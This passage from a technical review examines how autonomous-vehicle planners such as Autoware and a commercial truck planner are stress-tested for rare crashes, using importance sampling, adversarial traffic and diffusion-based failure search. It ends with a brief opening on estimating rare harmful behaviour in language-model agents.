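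Mahboob and colleagues propose a different method that does not need a simulator to resemble reality closely. Before each real test, an algorithm uses varied simulators to bet on whether the result will be above or below the current average. The final estimate weights each real result by the size of the bet placed on it. They prove that this weighted estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the plain average exactly when the reduction in variance exceeds the squared bias from the weighting. In one demonstration, they estimate how accurately a robot arm picks up and places objects.

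That may work well for average performance, but it can't help with failures too rare to appear in the real tests. If every real test passes, every result is zero, and so is any weighted average of them.

The rule of three also limits bias correction. If all 200 track tests agree with the simulator, the real car could still fail in up to 1.5% of the situations where the simulated one passes. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3 million real tests with no disagreements, as many as it would take to certify the car without a simulator.

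## Traffic with many road users

Some crashes happen only when several road users act in a particular combination. For example, a car cuts in, the car under test brakes hard, and the driver behind reacts too late. Neither of the other two drivers would have caused a crash alone. The second question the Stanford reviewers left open was how to find such failures efficiently. The first difficulty is the number of combinations.

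If each road user chooses among five actions at every step, such as braking or changing lane, one road user can behave in 5^20, or about 10^14, ways over 20 steps. Four road users together can behave in 5^80, or about 10^56, ways, and each further road user multiplies the total by about 10^14.

This growth makes any method that has to cover the whole space, such as a grid of tests, unworkable. It doesn't affect the rule of three, because 3,000 random runs without a failure support the same bound whether the scene has one other car or fifty. But failures that need a coincidence are usually rare. If a failure requires two drivers to make independent mistakes, each of which occurs in 1 run in 1,000, the combination occurs in 1 run in a million. Random testing would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

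### Working backwards from a crash

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a simulated car that turns left from a side road onto a two-lane road, where other cars have right of way. The disturbances are the other drivers' deviations from normal driving. At each 0.18-second step, a driver can brake or accelerate more than usual, switch the turn signal on or off, or change plans about turning. The milder changes of speed each have a probability of 1% per step, and the other disturbances 0.1%. Corso and colleagues had no traffic data for these numbers, so they made larger disturbances rarer.

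Dynamic programming avoids listing every sequence of disturbances. Many sequences lead to the same state, meaning the same positions, speeds, lanes and turn signals, and the chance of a crash from there on is the same however the cars got there. The method therefore calculates v(s), the probability of a crash from state s, once for each state:

- If s is a crash, v(s) = 1.
- If the run has ended without a crash, v(s) = 0.
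- Otherwise, v(s) is the sum of p(x | s) × v(s′) over all disturbances x. Here p(x | s) is the probability of x in state s, and s′ is the state that follows.

The calculation starts from the crashes and works backwards to the situations that lead to them. Its results also show how to produce crashes on purpose. In each state, the tester picks disturbance x with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s).

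For example, another driver might continue normally 99% of the time, after which the crash probability is 0.1%, and speed up the other 1% of the time, after which it is 50%. The overall crash probability is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. Speeding up accounts for about 83% of that probability, so the tester makes the driver speed up in about 83% of runs.

When the tester multiplies these probabilities along a run, every v cancels except the first and the last. The tester therefore samples each run that ends in a crash with probability equal to its share of all crashes. This is the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling, and dynamic programming can compute it if there are few enough states and the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance. A program with hidden internal memory, such as the compiled version of ACAS X, would not meet the second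 condition.

### Splitting the scene into pairs

Each car in the simulation has 15 possible positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, which makes 900 states. Two cars have 900², or 810,000, joint states, which a computer can handle easily. Five cars have 900^5, or about 6 × 10^14, and storing one probability for each would take almost 5 million gigabytes.

Corso and colleagues therefore solved four small problems, each with the tested car and one other driver. They then combined the four solutions, v₁ to v₄, into an estimate for the full scene:

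v(s) ≈ w₀v₀(s) + w₁v₁(s) + w₂v₂(s) + w₃v₃(s) + w₄v₄(s).

A small neural network learns the correction term v₀ from simulations of all five cars. A second network sets the weights, which depend on the state and add up to 1. During training, the program uses the current estimate to select which disturbances to simulate, then reweights the resulting crashes to correct for that selection.

| How the tester chose disturbances | Crashes per 1,000 runs, two cars | Crashes per 1,000 runs, five cars |
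|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | 8 | 1.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 9 | 2.7 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 50 | 33 |
| Dynamic programming (with pairs for five cars) | 167 | 222 |

In the five-car scene, the method produced about 200 times as many crashes as Monte Carlo testing. It produced only about seven times as many as testing with all disturbances equally likely, but that approach found crashes that required long strings of improbable behaviour.

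The estimates of v are still far from exact. Exact estimates would make every run end in a crash if one was possible from its start, but 78% of the five-car runs ended safely. Exact estimates would also make the crashes as likely, on average, as those from Monte Carlo testing. If the published likelihood scores are averages per step, as they appear to be, a typical 19-step crash from this method is thousands of times less likely than one from Monte Carlo testing. Corso and colleagues left estimating a failure probability from such runs to future work.

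### Crashes that no pair contains

Splitting the scene into pairs can miss the crash described at the start of this section. With only the car that cuts in, the tested car brakes safely. With only the car behind, it has no reason to brake. The crash probability is zero for both pairs, so any weighted average of the two is also zero, and the estimate for the full scene depends entirely on the correction v₀.

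A weighted average of pairwise risks also understates the risk from separate threats. If two cars each have an independent 10% chance of hitting the tested car, the chance that at least one hits it is 19%, but the weighted average is only 10%, so the correction has to add the other 9 percentage points.

The network can learn about a joint crash only if one occurs during training. If the simulator produces a particular crash in 1 run in 10,000, then 1,000 training runs have about a 10% chance of including it. If none of them does, the network learns to treat the states leading to the crash as safe, and the formula for π then picks the disturbances that lead there even less often. The estimated risk never reaches exactly zero, so the search would presumably find the crash eventually. At best, though, it would be certain to do so only as the number of runs goes to infinity, and Corso and colleagues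 do not prove that this happens.

Corso and colleagues also let only one driver act at each step, which reduced the choices from 7^4 = 2,401 to 28. If the four drivers acted independently with the stated probabilities, two or more would deviate in the same step in about 6.5% of 20-step runs. The method cannot produce any of those runs, and they acknowledge that the restriction simplifies the failures the method can find.

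In the illustrated five-car failure, a driver signals a turn but goes straight on, and the tested car pulls out too early. Four other cars are present, but only one is needed to mislead the tested car. The experiment shows that the method can find two-car failures in heavier traffic, but it is much weaker evidence that the method finds failures that need three cars.

### The curse of rarity

A neural network could in principle learn to control all the surrounding cars at once. The huge number of possibilities doesn't rule this out, since networks have mastered the board game Go, which has far too many positions to list. But a network can learn from every game of Go because each one ends in a win or a loss, while almost every run in realistic traffic ends without a crash and so teaches it little.

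Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of crashes is a separate problem from the size of the space of possible situations. Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the program averages over many simulated moments to estimate which adjustment would improve the result. A moment when no crash is possible should add zero to this average, but the estimate of what it adds contains random noise. With millions of such moments, the noise hides the contribution of the few moments when a crash is possible.

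Suppose 1,000 moments in a million are critical and all million carry equally strong noise. Leaving out the other 999,000 preserves the whole signal and cuts the noise in the average to about a thirtieth. Liu and Feng prove that leaving out uncritical moments never changes the expected average or increases its variance. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, the fraction of the variance that remains is no larger than the fraction of moments kept. They think equal noise is a fair assumption at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random.

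The theorem requires someone to know which moments are critical. Liu and Feng point out that the network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes, so keeping only the crashes would not work. Even a run that ends in a crash may contain long stretches without danger.

### Training on critical moments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) turned this idea into a testing method. The paper calls a state uncritical if nothing the surrounding drivers do next can change the probability of a crash. In practice, the method estimates the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second, and treats states with no appreciable risk as uncritical. The training program deletes those states and joins the remaining ones, so a crash at the end of a run affects what the network learns about the critical moments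 before it.

In the first experiment, a network controlled the eight cars nearest to the tested car on a three-lane highway. Every tenth of a second, each car could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations, giving about 10^12 combinations per step. The network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. It learned to cause crashes when trained with dense reinforcement learning, which discarded 99.3% of the steps, but made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used them all.

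Some of the crashes required several cars. In one, three cars surrounded the tested car by cutting in, changing lane and accelerating. In another, a car cut in and made the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a car behind changed lane and hit it. The 28 time steps in between were not safety-critical. An ordinary learning program would have had to trace the crash back through all of them, while the dense version connected the two manoeuvres directly.

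This first experiment was falsification, because the reward did not depend on how likely the manoeuvres were. It showed that a network can learn to coordinate several cars, but not how often real drivers would make the same manoeuvres.

### Estimating a crash rate in hostile traffic

To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues used the network only to set the probability, at each critical moment, that the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile manoeuvre. All the other cars follow a model based on recorded driving.

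Importance weights then correct the crash rate, as in the highway tests. The weight changes only at moments the test alters, so altering a few moments of a long drive avoids the huge variation in weights that comes from altering every step.

The estimate is unbiased because the other cars keep their ordinary behaviour and can still make mistakes. But the test makes only one car hostile at a time. It can make successive hostile manoeuvres by different cars more likely, because it can pick a different car at the next step. When a crash needs two unusual actions at the same instant, the test raises the chance of only one of them, so a finite test may miss such crashes and underestimate the crash rate, just as a test of gusts from one side can.

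Feng and colleagues found that training could make the test underestimate the crash rate. The training penalises the network for each crash in proportion to its weight, because heavily weighted crashes make the estimate vary more. A network that learns only from its own runs can therefore improve its score by avoiding crashes with large weights. When they trained a network this way, crashes became more common during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made the most dangerous car hostile 1% of the time. Corso and colleagues' pairwise method also uses its current estimate to choose its training runs, so it may have a similar weakness.

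Feng and colleagues calculated that ordinary testing on a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway needs 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Testing with the hostile traffic needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. The speed-up ranged from 940 to 2,300 times in seven highway set-ups with trips of up to 25 kilometres, and was about 2,400 times on a simulated German roundabout. These figures exclude the training, which used 500 processor cores.

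They also checked the method against 234 million ordinary runs and found good agreement. At a rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, those runs would contain about 37 crashes. A type of crash that makes up 3% of the total would appear about once among them, so the comparison could not show whether the hostile traffic had failed to produce it.

### A real car among virtual ones

For the vehicle tests, Feng and colleagues fitted a Lincoln MKZ with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and drove it on two closed tracks in Michigan. One was a 4-kilometre highway loop and the other was Mcity, which imitates city streets. The surrounding traffic was simulated, so a crash harmed nobody.

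| Track | Tests with hostile traffic | Calculated tests with ordinary traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway loop | 156 | 25 million | about 160,000 times |
| Mcity | 117 | 21 million | about 180,000 times |

Both crash estimates reached 30% precision. At least about 25 of the 156 highway tests must have ended in a crash for the margin to be that narrow. As in the gust example, the margin does not account for kinds of crash that never occurred in the tests. Nobody could check the estimate directly either, because that would take 25 million laps of the highway track, or 100 million kilometres.

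These speed-ups are far larger than those in simulation, partly because Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic model for the track tests. With the detailed model, they expected to need around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group. The simulated highway results are therefore a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic. Michigan Engineering (2023), the university's news service, gave a lower figure of "thousands of times" when it announced the study.

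The track tests also left out much of the driving task. The simulator sent the positions and speeds of the virtual cars to the real car by radio, so the real car's cameras and other sensors did not have to detect them. The tests showed how Autoware responds to traffic that it perceives correctly.

### Autoware in TeraSim

The Michigan group later built its hostile traffic into an open-source simulator, described in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025). TeraSim adds cyclists, pedestrians, construction zones and blocked lanes. It also lets all road users react to one another, so a closed lane causes congestion that the tested car has to handle.

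Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of Autoware through about 6,000 simulated trips around Mcity. They tested only its planning software, which they gave the correct positions of all surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. After reweighting, they estimated one crash every 240 miles. They put the average human driver's rate at one every 540,000 miles.

In one of the crashes, a car cut in front of the tested car, which braked to a complete stop. After the other car drove away, the tested car accelerated so cautiously that the driver behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues do not consider the tested car the main cause, but they think it could have reduced the risk by moving off faster or not stopping completely. Splitting traffic into pairs of road users can miss this kind of failure, because it depends on how the car's response to one driver affects another.

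Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate 3.01 × 10^−3 crashes per mile from about 3,500 trips, which differs from Sun and colleagues' result for the same software on the same simulated streets. Both papers give 936 hours of computing time, so they may have used some of the same runs. Liu and colleagues excluded trips in which the simulator or the car behaved abnormally, such as when the car got stuck, which may explain part of the difference. They also used a higher crash rate for human drivers, so they describe Autoware as about 1,000 times worse than a human, compared with 2,000 times in Sun and colleagues' paper.

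By either figure, Autoware clearly could not drive safely in this simulator. However, most of its crashes may have had little to do with complicated traffic. Liu and colleagues also gave it 723 short tests in 14 standard situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. It crashed in 224 of the tests, including all 51 in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane. In another test, it braked late and too gently and hit a pedestrian who had been almost 15 metres away at the start. A car that often fails with a single other road user will probably crash often in dense traffic too.

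The long simulated trips were more useful for finding faults that nobody had thought to test for. In a small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after planning a new path around a car that was edging in, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection to let a car from the side pass, although that car had a red light. Its prediction software did not take traffic lights into account.

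TeraSim does not speed up the search for every such fault. To choose which driver to make hostile, it estimates how likely each manoeuvre is to cause a crash if a human were driving the tested car. It makes the dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times as frequent. If the tested software has a weakness that a human driver lacks, the estimate may be zero, and the simulator leaves the traffic unchanged. A fault like this that appears once in a million miles of ordinary traffic could take about a million simulated miles to find.

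### Generating whole traffic scenes

More recent work searches directly among the trajectories of all the road users. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, use a diffusion model, a neural network that produces data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Theirs learned from recorded traffic, so without interference it generates ordinary driving. The search works as follows:

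1. It simulates the scene normally and calculates the time to collision for every pair of road users.
2. It looks for groups whose members are all at risk of hitting one another, and selects the road users that appear most often in such groups.
3. A small language model removes candidates that could not plausibly affect the tested car, such as parked cars.
4. Where possible, the search arranges the rest in a chain, in which a distant car puts pressure on a second car, which puts pressure on a third, and only the last one threatens the tested car.
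5. While the diffusion model removes the noise, the search nudges the selected cars towards that pattern and penalises large departures from ordinary traffic.

The chain in step 4 covers interactions in which the first car may never come near the tested car. A pairwise split accounts for these only through its correction. The next table compares the method with three earlier ones on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. The realism score measures how closely the cars' movements match real ones, and higher is better.

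| Method | Collision rate | Realism score | Runs in which a vehicle left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.20% |
| STRIVE | 51.3% | 0.61 | 3.31% |
| CCDiff | 39.9% | 0.70 | 4.11% |
| Guo and colleagues | 60.3% | 0.74 | 0.14% |

Guo and colleagues' method found more collisions than the earlier methods and produced fewer impossible manoeuvres. On a second dataset, nuPlan, its collision rate was 78.57%, compared with 57.14% for the only other method tested there. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so they may come from a small number of runs.

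The 60% collision rate measures how often the search can make this driving program crash. The paper does not reweight the results to estimate how often the program would crash in ordinary traffic, so the rate is not a failure probability. The rate also can't be used to rank driving programs by safety, because a second program crashed half as often under the same attack, but its typical impact was at about 20 metres per second instead of 2.

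Guo and colleagues also retrained the tested driving program on the crashes they had found. A mild attack no longer caused any collisions in the scenes used for retraining, but in new scenes the collision rate fell by only 30% to 37.5%.

### Whether the traffic is realistic

Crashes in hostile traffic are easy to dismiss if no real driver would behave that way. A search for crashes can easily make the traffic less realistic. When Guo and colleagues removed the part of their method that keeps the cars' movements feasible, the collision rate rose from 51% to 88%, and vehicles left the road about 14 times as often.

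The realism score compares statistics of the cars' movements with real data. It can detect impossible acceleration but may miss three cars that each move smoothly while surrounding a fourth in a way real drivers almost never would. The penalty on departures from ordinary traffic is more informative. It limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely a scene is under attack than in ordinary traffic. If the divergence were 14, a typical scene would be about a million times more likely under attack. The published results give the realism score but not the divergence, so readers can't tell how rare the collisions would be in ordinary traffic.

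Even a realistic crash is not evidence of a fault in the tested car if the car could not have avoided it. For their short tests, Liu and colleagues calculated how hard the car would have had to brake or accelerate to avoid each collision, and left out cases that required more than any of the recorded human drivers had managed. Doing the same for a long trip is harder, because the car may have created the danger itself several seconds earlier.

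Reweighting partly answers the objection, because an absurd combination of manoeuvres receives a tiny weight and so hardly affects the estimated crash rate. This works only if the traffic model gives the right probabilities for combinations. Liu and colleagues support their traffic model by noting that its simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00 in Michigan. But they had set the simulated drivers' error rates to match the Michigan crash data, so the agreement is not an independent test. They acknowledge that reproducing human driving over long periods remains a significant challenge.

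The probabilities of joint mistakes are especially doubtful. Liu and colleagues' model assumes that drivers act independently given the current traffic situation, so the probability that two of them err at the same moment is the product of their separate probabilities. But real drivers' mistakes can have a shared cause, such as low sun or ice. Suppose that glare is present 1% of the time, and that each driver errs with a probability of 1 in 100 during glare and never otherwise. Each driver then errs 1 time in 10,000 overall, so a model that ignores glare gives a probability of 1 in 100 million that both err together. The true probability is 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. Matching the model's overall crash rate to the real one would probably not reveal this error, because each driver's own error rate is correct.

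## A commercial truck planner

Much of the driving software in the traffic tests was open-source or written for research, and some of it crashed easily. Commercial software should fail far less often, which leaves a search with less to find. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two search methods on the planner of a driverless truck, the software that chooses its path and speed. They present the study as the first use of either method on a commercial planner. (Norden and colleagues had tested OpenPilot, also a commercial product, with other methods in 2019.)

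Torc Robotics, the Daimler Truck subsidiary that develops the truck, supported the study and employs three of its nine authors. Torc's *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025) gives 2027 as the target for commercial long-haul service in the United States.

### A car cuts in

On a simulated highway, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane. At every time step, the tester adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. These errors are the disturbances, and a run fails if the two vehicles collide.

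The errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the other vehicle is x metres away lengthwise and y metres away sideways, the standard deviations in metres are

lengthwise: 0.02x + 1
sideways: 0.00625y + 0.2.

For a car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, these come to 2 metres and about 0.23 metres.

Warner and colleagues' formula specifies the largest errors that a sensor may make. They did not measure these figures on Torc's sensors, because real sensor errors are expensive to characterise and differ between hardware configurations. They argue that a sensor within these limits makes errors no larger than the simulated ones, so the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation.

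The argument accounts for the size of the errors but not for how long they persist. The model draws a new error at each step, so errors to the left and right mostly cancel out. A misaligned sensor might instead place every vehicle 0.2 metres too far left at every step. An error of that size is ordinary in a single step, but if the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the chance that they average at least that far left over 20 steps is about 4 in a million. A sensor with small but persistent errors could therefore cause some failures far more often than the model predicts.

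### The results

Warner and colleagues first ran 2,000 Monte Carlo tests and saw no collisions. The errors were large enough to matter, since the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic that is common in academic studies, crashed in 40.1% of its runs.

By the rule of three, 2,000 clean runs support a failure probability of at most 0.15% at 95% confidence. This is a weak bound for a truck. If a truck met one such cut-in every 100 miles, a failure probability of 0.15% would mean a collision about every 67,000 miles, roughly eight times the crash rate that the TeraSim paper gives for human drivers.

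The two searches did find collisions. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues had used on ACAS X, trains an adversary to cause likely failures. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) trains a generative model to produce many different ones.

| Method | Final runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the failures | Typical speed difference at impact | Computing cost per collision |
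|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | 2,000 | 0% | – | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 13 m/s | 2 cents |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 11 m/s | 52 cents |

Warner and colleagues write that adaptive stress testing and DiFS found failures in just 300 runs each, but each method had first used 1,000 training runs. The researchers also used about 4,500 runs to choose settings for adaptive stress testing. Still, DiFS had 24 collisions during its 1,000 training runs, so it clearly outperformed Monte Carlo testing over the same number of runs.

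### Why the percentages are not failure probabilities

Each search chooses the errors, so the 94.6% and the 3.1% measure how well it causes collisions. In the tuning trials, the share of runs with a collision ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on settings such as the learning rate.

We can't even use the percentages to rank situations by danger. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) used a version of DiFS on a simulated car crossing an intersection while another car approaches from one of four directions. They also ran up to 707 million Monte Carlo tests per direction, over three weeks on a computer cluster, to measure the actual failure rates.

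| Direction of the other car | Failures per million Monte Carlo runs | Share of the search's runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% |
| West | 22 | 0.9% |
| East | 93 | 1.6% |
| North | 757 | 0.5% |

The search produced its highest percentage of failures in the situation where real failures were rarest. Failures were about 520 times rarer when the other car came from the south than when it came from the north, but the search produced them 44 times as often.

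Warner and colleagues could have used importance weights to estimate a failure probability from a search's results, as Delecki and colleagues did in their pendulum tests, but they did not calculate the weights. For adaptive stress testing, the weighted estimate would probably have been far too low, because the method found failures that were extremely unlikely under the disturbance model and rarely or never found more likely ones.

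### How diffusion-based failure sampling works

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced DiFS. It uses a diffusion model, the type of network that Guo and colleagues used to generate traffic. Here the network generates whole sequences of disturbances, and takes the desired robustness as an extra input. For the truck, robustness is the shortest distance to the other vehicle during the run. The method works as follows:

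1. Draw sequences of position errors from the disturbance model, simulate a run with each, and record its robustness.
2. Train the diffusion model on these sequences and their robustness values.
3. Set a threshold that separates the least safe share α of the runs from the rest.
4. Ask the model for new sequences, with desired robustness values spread evenly between the threshold and failure. Simulate them and record the robustness they actually have.
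5. Add the new runs to the collection and lower the threshold to match the least safe share of them. Retrain the model on the less safe part of the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until at least the share α of new runs fail.

In the truck study α was 30%, so a first batch of 500 runs would put the threshold just above the 150 closest passes.

Step 4 lets the method reach a collision even when its data contain none. If position errors lean further left as the passing distance falls from 5 to 4 to 3 metres, the model can continue that trend to a distance of zero. Because this is extrapolation, a failure with no near misses leading up to it will be harder to find.

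### One failure pattern or many

Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing converged on a single pattern of failure, while DiFS found failures that were more varied and more likely. The reward used in adaptive stress testing explains much of this difference. As in the ACAS X tests, it adds up the log-probabilities of the disturbances, so likely disturbances score higher. If a run ends without a collision, the adversary also loses 5,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre by which the vehicles missed each other.

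Suppose the adversary uses fairly ordinary errors that lose it 1,500 points per run and cause a collision 3% of the time. With a 5,000-point penalty for each safe run, its average score is about −1,500 − 0.97 × 5,000 = −6,350, before any penalty for distance. If it uses extreme errors that lose it 2,870 points and cause a collision 94.6% of the time, the average is about −3,140, so it scores better with the implausible errors. In the trials, the adversary generally found fewer but more likely failures when the penalty for safe runs was lower.

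The adversary also earns no extra reward for finding a different kind of failure. Its training algorithm encourages some randomness, but once one kind of failure scores well, it mostly produces variations on that kind. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had seen the same repetition in tests at a pedestrian crossing. They added a reward for collisions in which the road users' paths differed from those in earlier collisions. Warner and colleagues mention this option but did not use it.

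DiFS trains its diffusion model to reproduce all the sequences the method keeps, rather than aiming for a single best run, so it can preserve several different routes to a near miss at once. Delecki and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a simulated spacecraft that must touch down on a landing pad despite sensor errors and misses the pad in about 1 run in 1.8 million.

After training, adaptive stress testing made the spacecraft miss in 91% of runs, but those failures resembled only 3% of a sample of 1,000 real ones. DiFS made it miss in 67% of runs, and its failures resembled 88% of the sample. Collecting those 1,000 real failures took 2 billion Monte Carlo runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

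There is much less evidence of variety in the truck's failures. DiFS produced only nine collisions in its final 300 runs, and nobody knows the full range of real failures.

The difference in likelihood is clearer, with average log-probabilities about 1,380 apart. If the runs were equally long, a typical failure from adaptive stress testing would be about 10^599 times less likely than one from DiFS. The actual ratio is uncertain because the log-probabilities are summed only up to the collision, so longer runs usually have lower totals. But run length could explain the whole gap only if the runs from adaptive stress testing were nearly twice as long.

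Warner and colleagues also describe the DiFS failures as about as likely as ordinary Monte Carlo runs. This comparison favours DiFS because runs stop at a collision, so a Monte Carlo run without one continues to the end and its total includes more steps. Equal totals would mean that the errors in the DiFS runs were less likely at each step.

### What is proved about convergence

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems for which they could collect real failures by Monte Carlo testing, and compared its results with those failures. There is no proof that DiFS converges, so the loop may never reach its stopping point, and if it does, the failures it produces by then may not occur in the right proportions.

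One reason for doubt is that the model learns partly from its own output, and the method doesn't reweight that output to correct the model's mistakes. If the model underproduced one kind of failure by 20% in each round, and each round built on the last, that kind would have about a third of its proper share after five rounds. Keeping earlier runs in the collection should slow this drift but can't rule it out.

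Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* that a diffusion model can reproduce almost any realistic distribution if its network has accurately learned how to remove noise. They add that guarantees for the training itself are currently out of reach. For DiFS, the distribution is that of the runs it has kept, so even a perfectly trained model would reproduce any gaps in those runs.

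Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, proved a result for a related search. Their method gives each run a score S, which should be higher for runs closer to failure, and multiplies the run's probability by e^(βS), where β sets the strength of the effect. Let p be the original failure probability, A the average of e^(βS) over failures, and B its average over safe runs. The share of runs that fail is then

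pA / [pA + (1 − p)B].

The search therefore makes failures more common exactly when A is greater than B. If p is one in a million and A is 1,000 times B, about 1 run in 1,000 fails. But a tester who has never seen a failure can't check how the score ranks failures. The condition also depends on the average over all failures, so a kind of failure with a low score can become rarer even as failures overall become more common.

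The truck search stopped long before it met the rule in step 6. With α at 30%, the loop should continue until 30% of new runs fail, but only about 3% did. Warner and colleagues explain that their simulator capped the total simulation time. The truck search used 1,000 simulations, while Delecki and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 per problem. On an F-16 problem with the same α, 69% of runs failed after training. A longer truck search would probably have found more collisions, and perhaps other kinds.

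### Grouping the failures

A failure found this way is a long list of position errors, which gives an engineer little idea of what went wrong. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising large tables of numbers, to find patterns in 300 failures from adaptive stress testing.

The method puts each run in a row, with one column per time step, and subtracts the average run from every row. It then finds the first principal component, which is the pattern over time that accounts for the largest share of the differences between runs. The second component accounts for the largest share of what the first leaves over, and so on. A few numbers, each measuring how much of one pattern a run contains, can then replace the run's full list of values.

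A clustering algorithm sorted the failures into three groups. Warner and colleagues converted each group back into a typical sequence of position errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". These sequences caused collisions in every scenario the team tried, so an engineer can replay three sequences instead of studying 300. The largest values in the components tended to come just before the collision, which shows when the truck is most sensitive to errors.

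The eigenfailures also revealed a flaw in the search. A collision required errors to the left, but the adversary first added unnecessary errors to the right.

All 300 failures came from one trained adversary, so the three groups are variations on what that adversary learned, not a list of the ways the truck can fail. The summary also loses much detail, since the first three components account for only 40% of the variation in the lengthwise errors.

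Lengthwise errors varied more between failures than sideways ones, so Warner and colleagues conclude that they affect the outcome more. This is doubtful, because the disturbance model already makes lengthwise errors at least several times larger. Also, if a collision requires a certain sideways error, that error will appear in every failure, and the method will remove it when it subtracts the average run. Replaying the failures with only one type of error at a time would settle the question.

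### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

Liu and colleagues had excluded unavoidable collisions from their short tests of Autoware. Warner and colleagues identified theirs afterwards, by calculating how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each of the nine DiFS collisions. Four would have required braking at more than 7 m/s², the truck's maximum. They classed these four as unavoidable and attributed the other five to the planner. In another ten runs, the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of a collision but did not touch.

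The classification is rough. The usual formula for required braking divides the square of the closing speed by twice the gap, so the result rises steeply just before any rear-end collision. At a closing speed of 11 m/s, the required braking passes 7 m/s² when the gap is still about 8 metres. Collisions that never passed the limit were therefore probably slow, or were sideways contacts, which the formula describes poorly. In a sideways contact, a low result doesn't show that braking would have helped.

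A collision classed as "unavoidable" may also have been avoidable earlier. The required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, while the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about two seconds before that. The planner was also working from false positions throughout, so even a good planner might have had no reason to brake if the errors placed a merging car in the next lane.

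Corso and colleagues accounted for blame during the search. They rewarded the adversary only when the tested car had broken Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that determine who caused a collision. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found at their pedestrian crossing without this change, but it had behaved improperly at some point in every collision found with it.

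### One scenario and no failure probability

The study covers a single cut-in scenario. Warner and colleagues also applied the trained adversary to versions with the cut-in distance 5 metres longer or shorter, and all 200 runs ended in a collision. The weakness is therefore not limited to one exact distance, but these tests do not show how the truck handles junctions, pedestrians or heavy traffic. The only disturbances were errors in one vehicle's position, so the tests did not include added errors in speed or heading. Warner and colleagues also did not compare the simulated failures with a real truck's behaviour.

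More Monte Carlo runs would have improved the bound at modest cost. The 2,000 runs each took about 47 seconds and cost 1.6 cents in computing time. At that rate, 300,000 runs would cost about $4,700, and if none failed, the bound would fall from 0.15% to 0.001%. They would take 164 days on one machine, or less than two days on a hundred machines if the simulator could run on that many at once.

The searches show that the planner can fail under the specified errors, and the 2,000 runs without a failure put an upper limit on how likely failure is. The published results are consistent with a failure probability of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion for this cut-in.

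## Language-model agents

A language-model agent decides what to do using a language model, a neural network that generates text, and acts by running code, editing files or calling other software. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test for harmful behaviour with hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If an agent is used a billion times, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per use means about a million failures, while 1 in a billion means about one.

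If an agent completes 10,000 test runs without a harmful action, the rule of three implies that its failure probability could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 300,000 harmful actions in a billion uses. Lowering that bound to one harmful action in a billion uses would take about 3 billion clean runs.

### Two kinds of disturbance

An agent's runs differ partly because users make different requests and the agent reads different files and web pages. The model's output is also partly random. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore lead to a refusal on most runs and a harmful answer on a few.

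Testers with full access to the model know the exact probability of each token it samples, and can multiply these to get the probability of any complete output. Vehicle testers never have a disturbance model that accurate.

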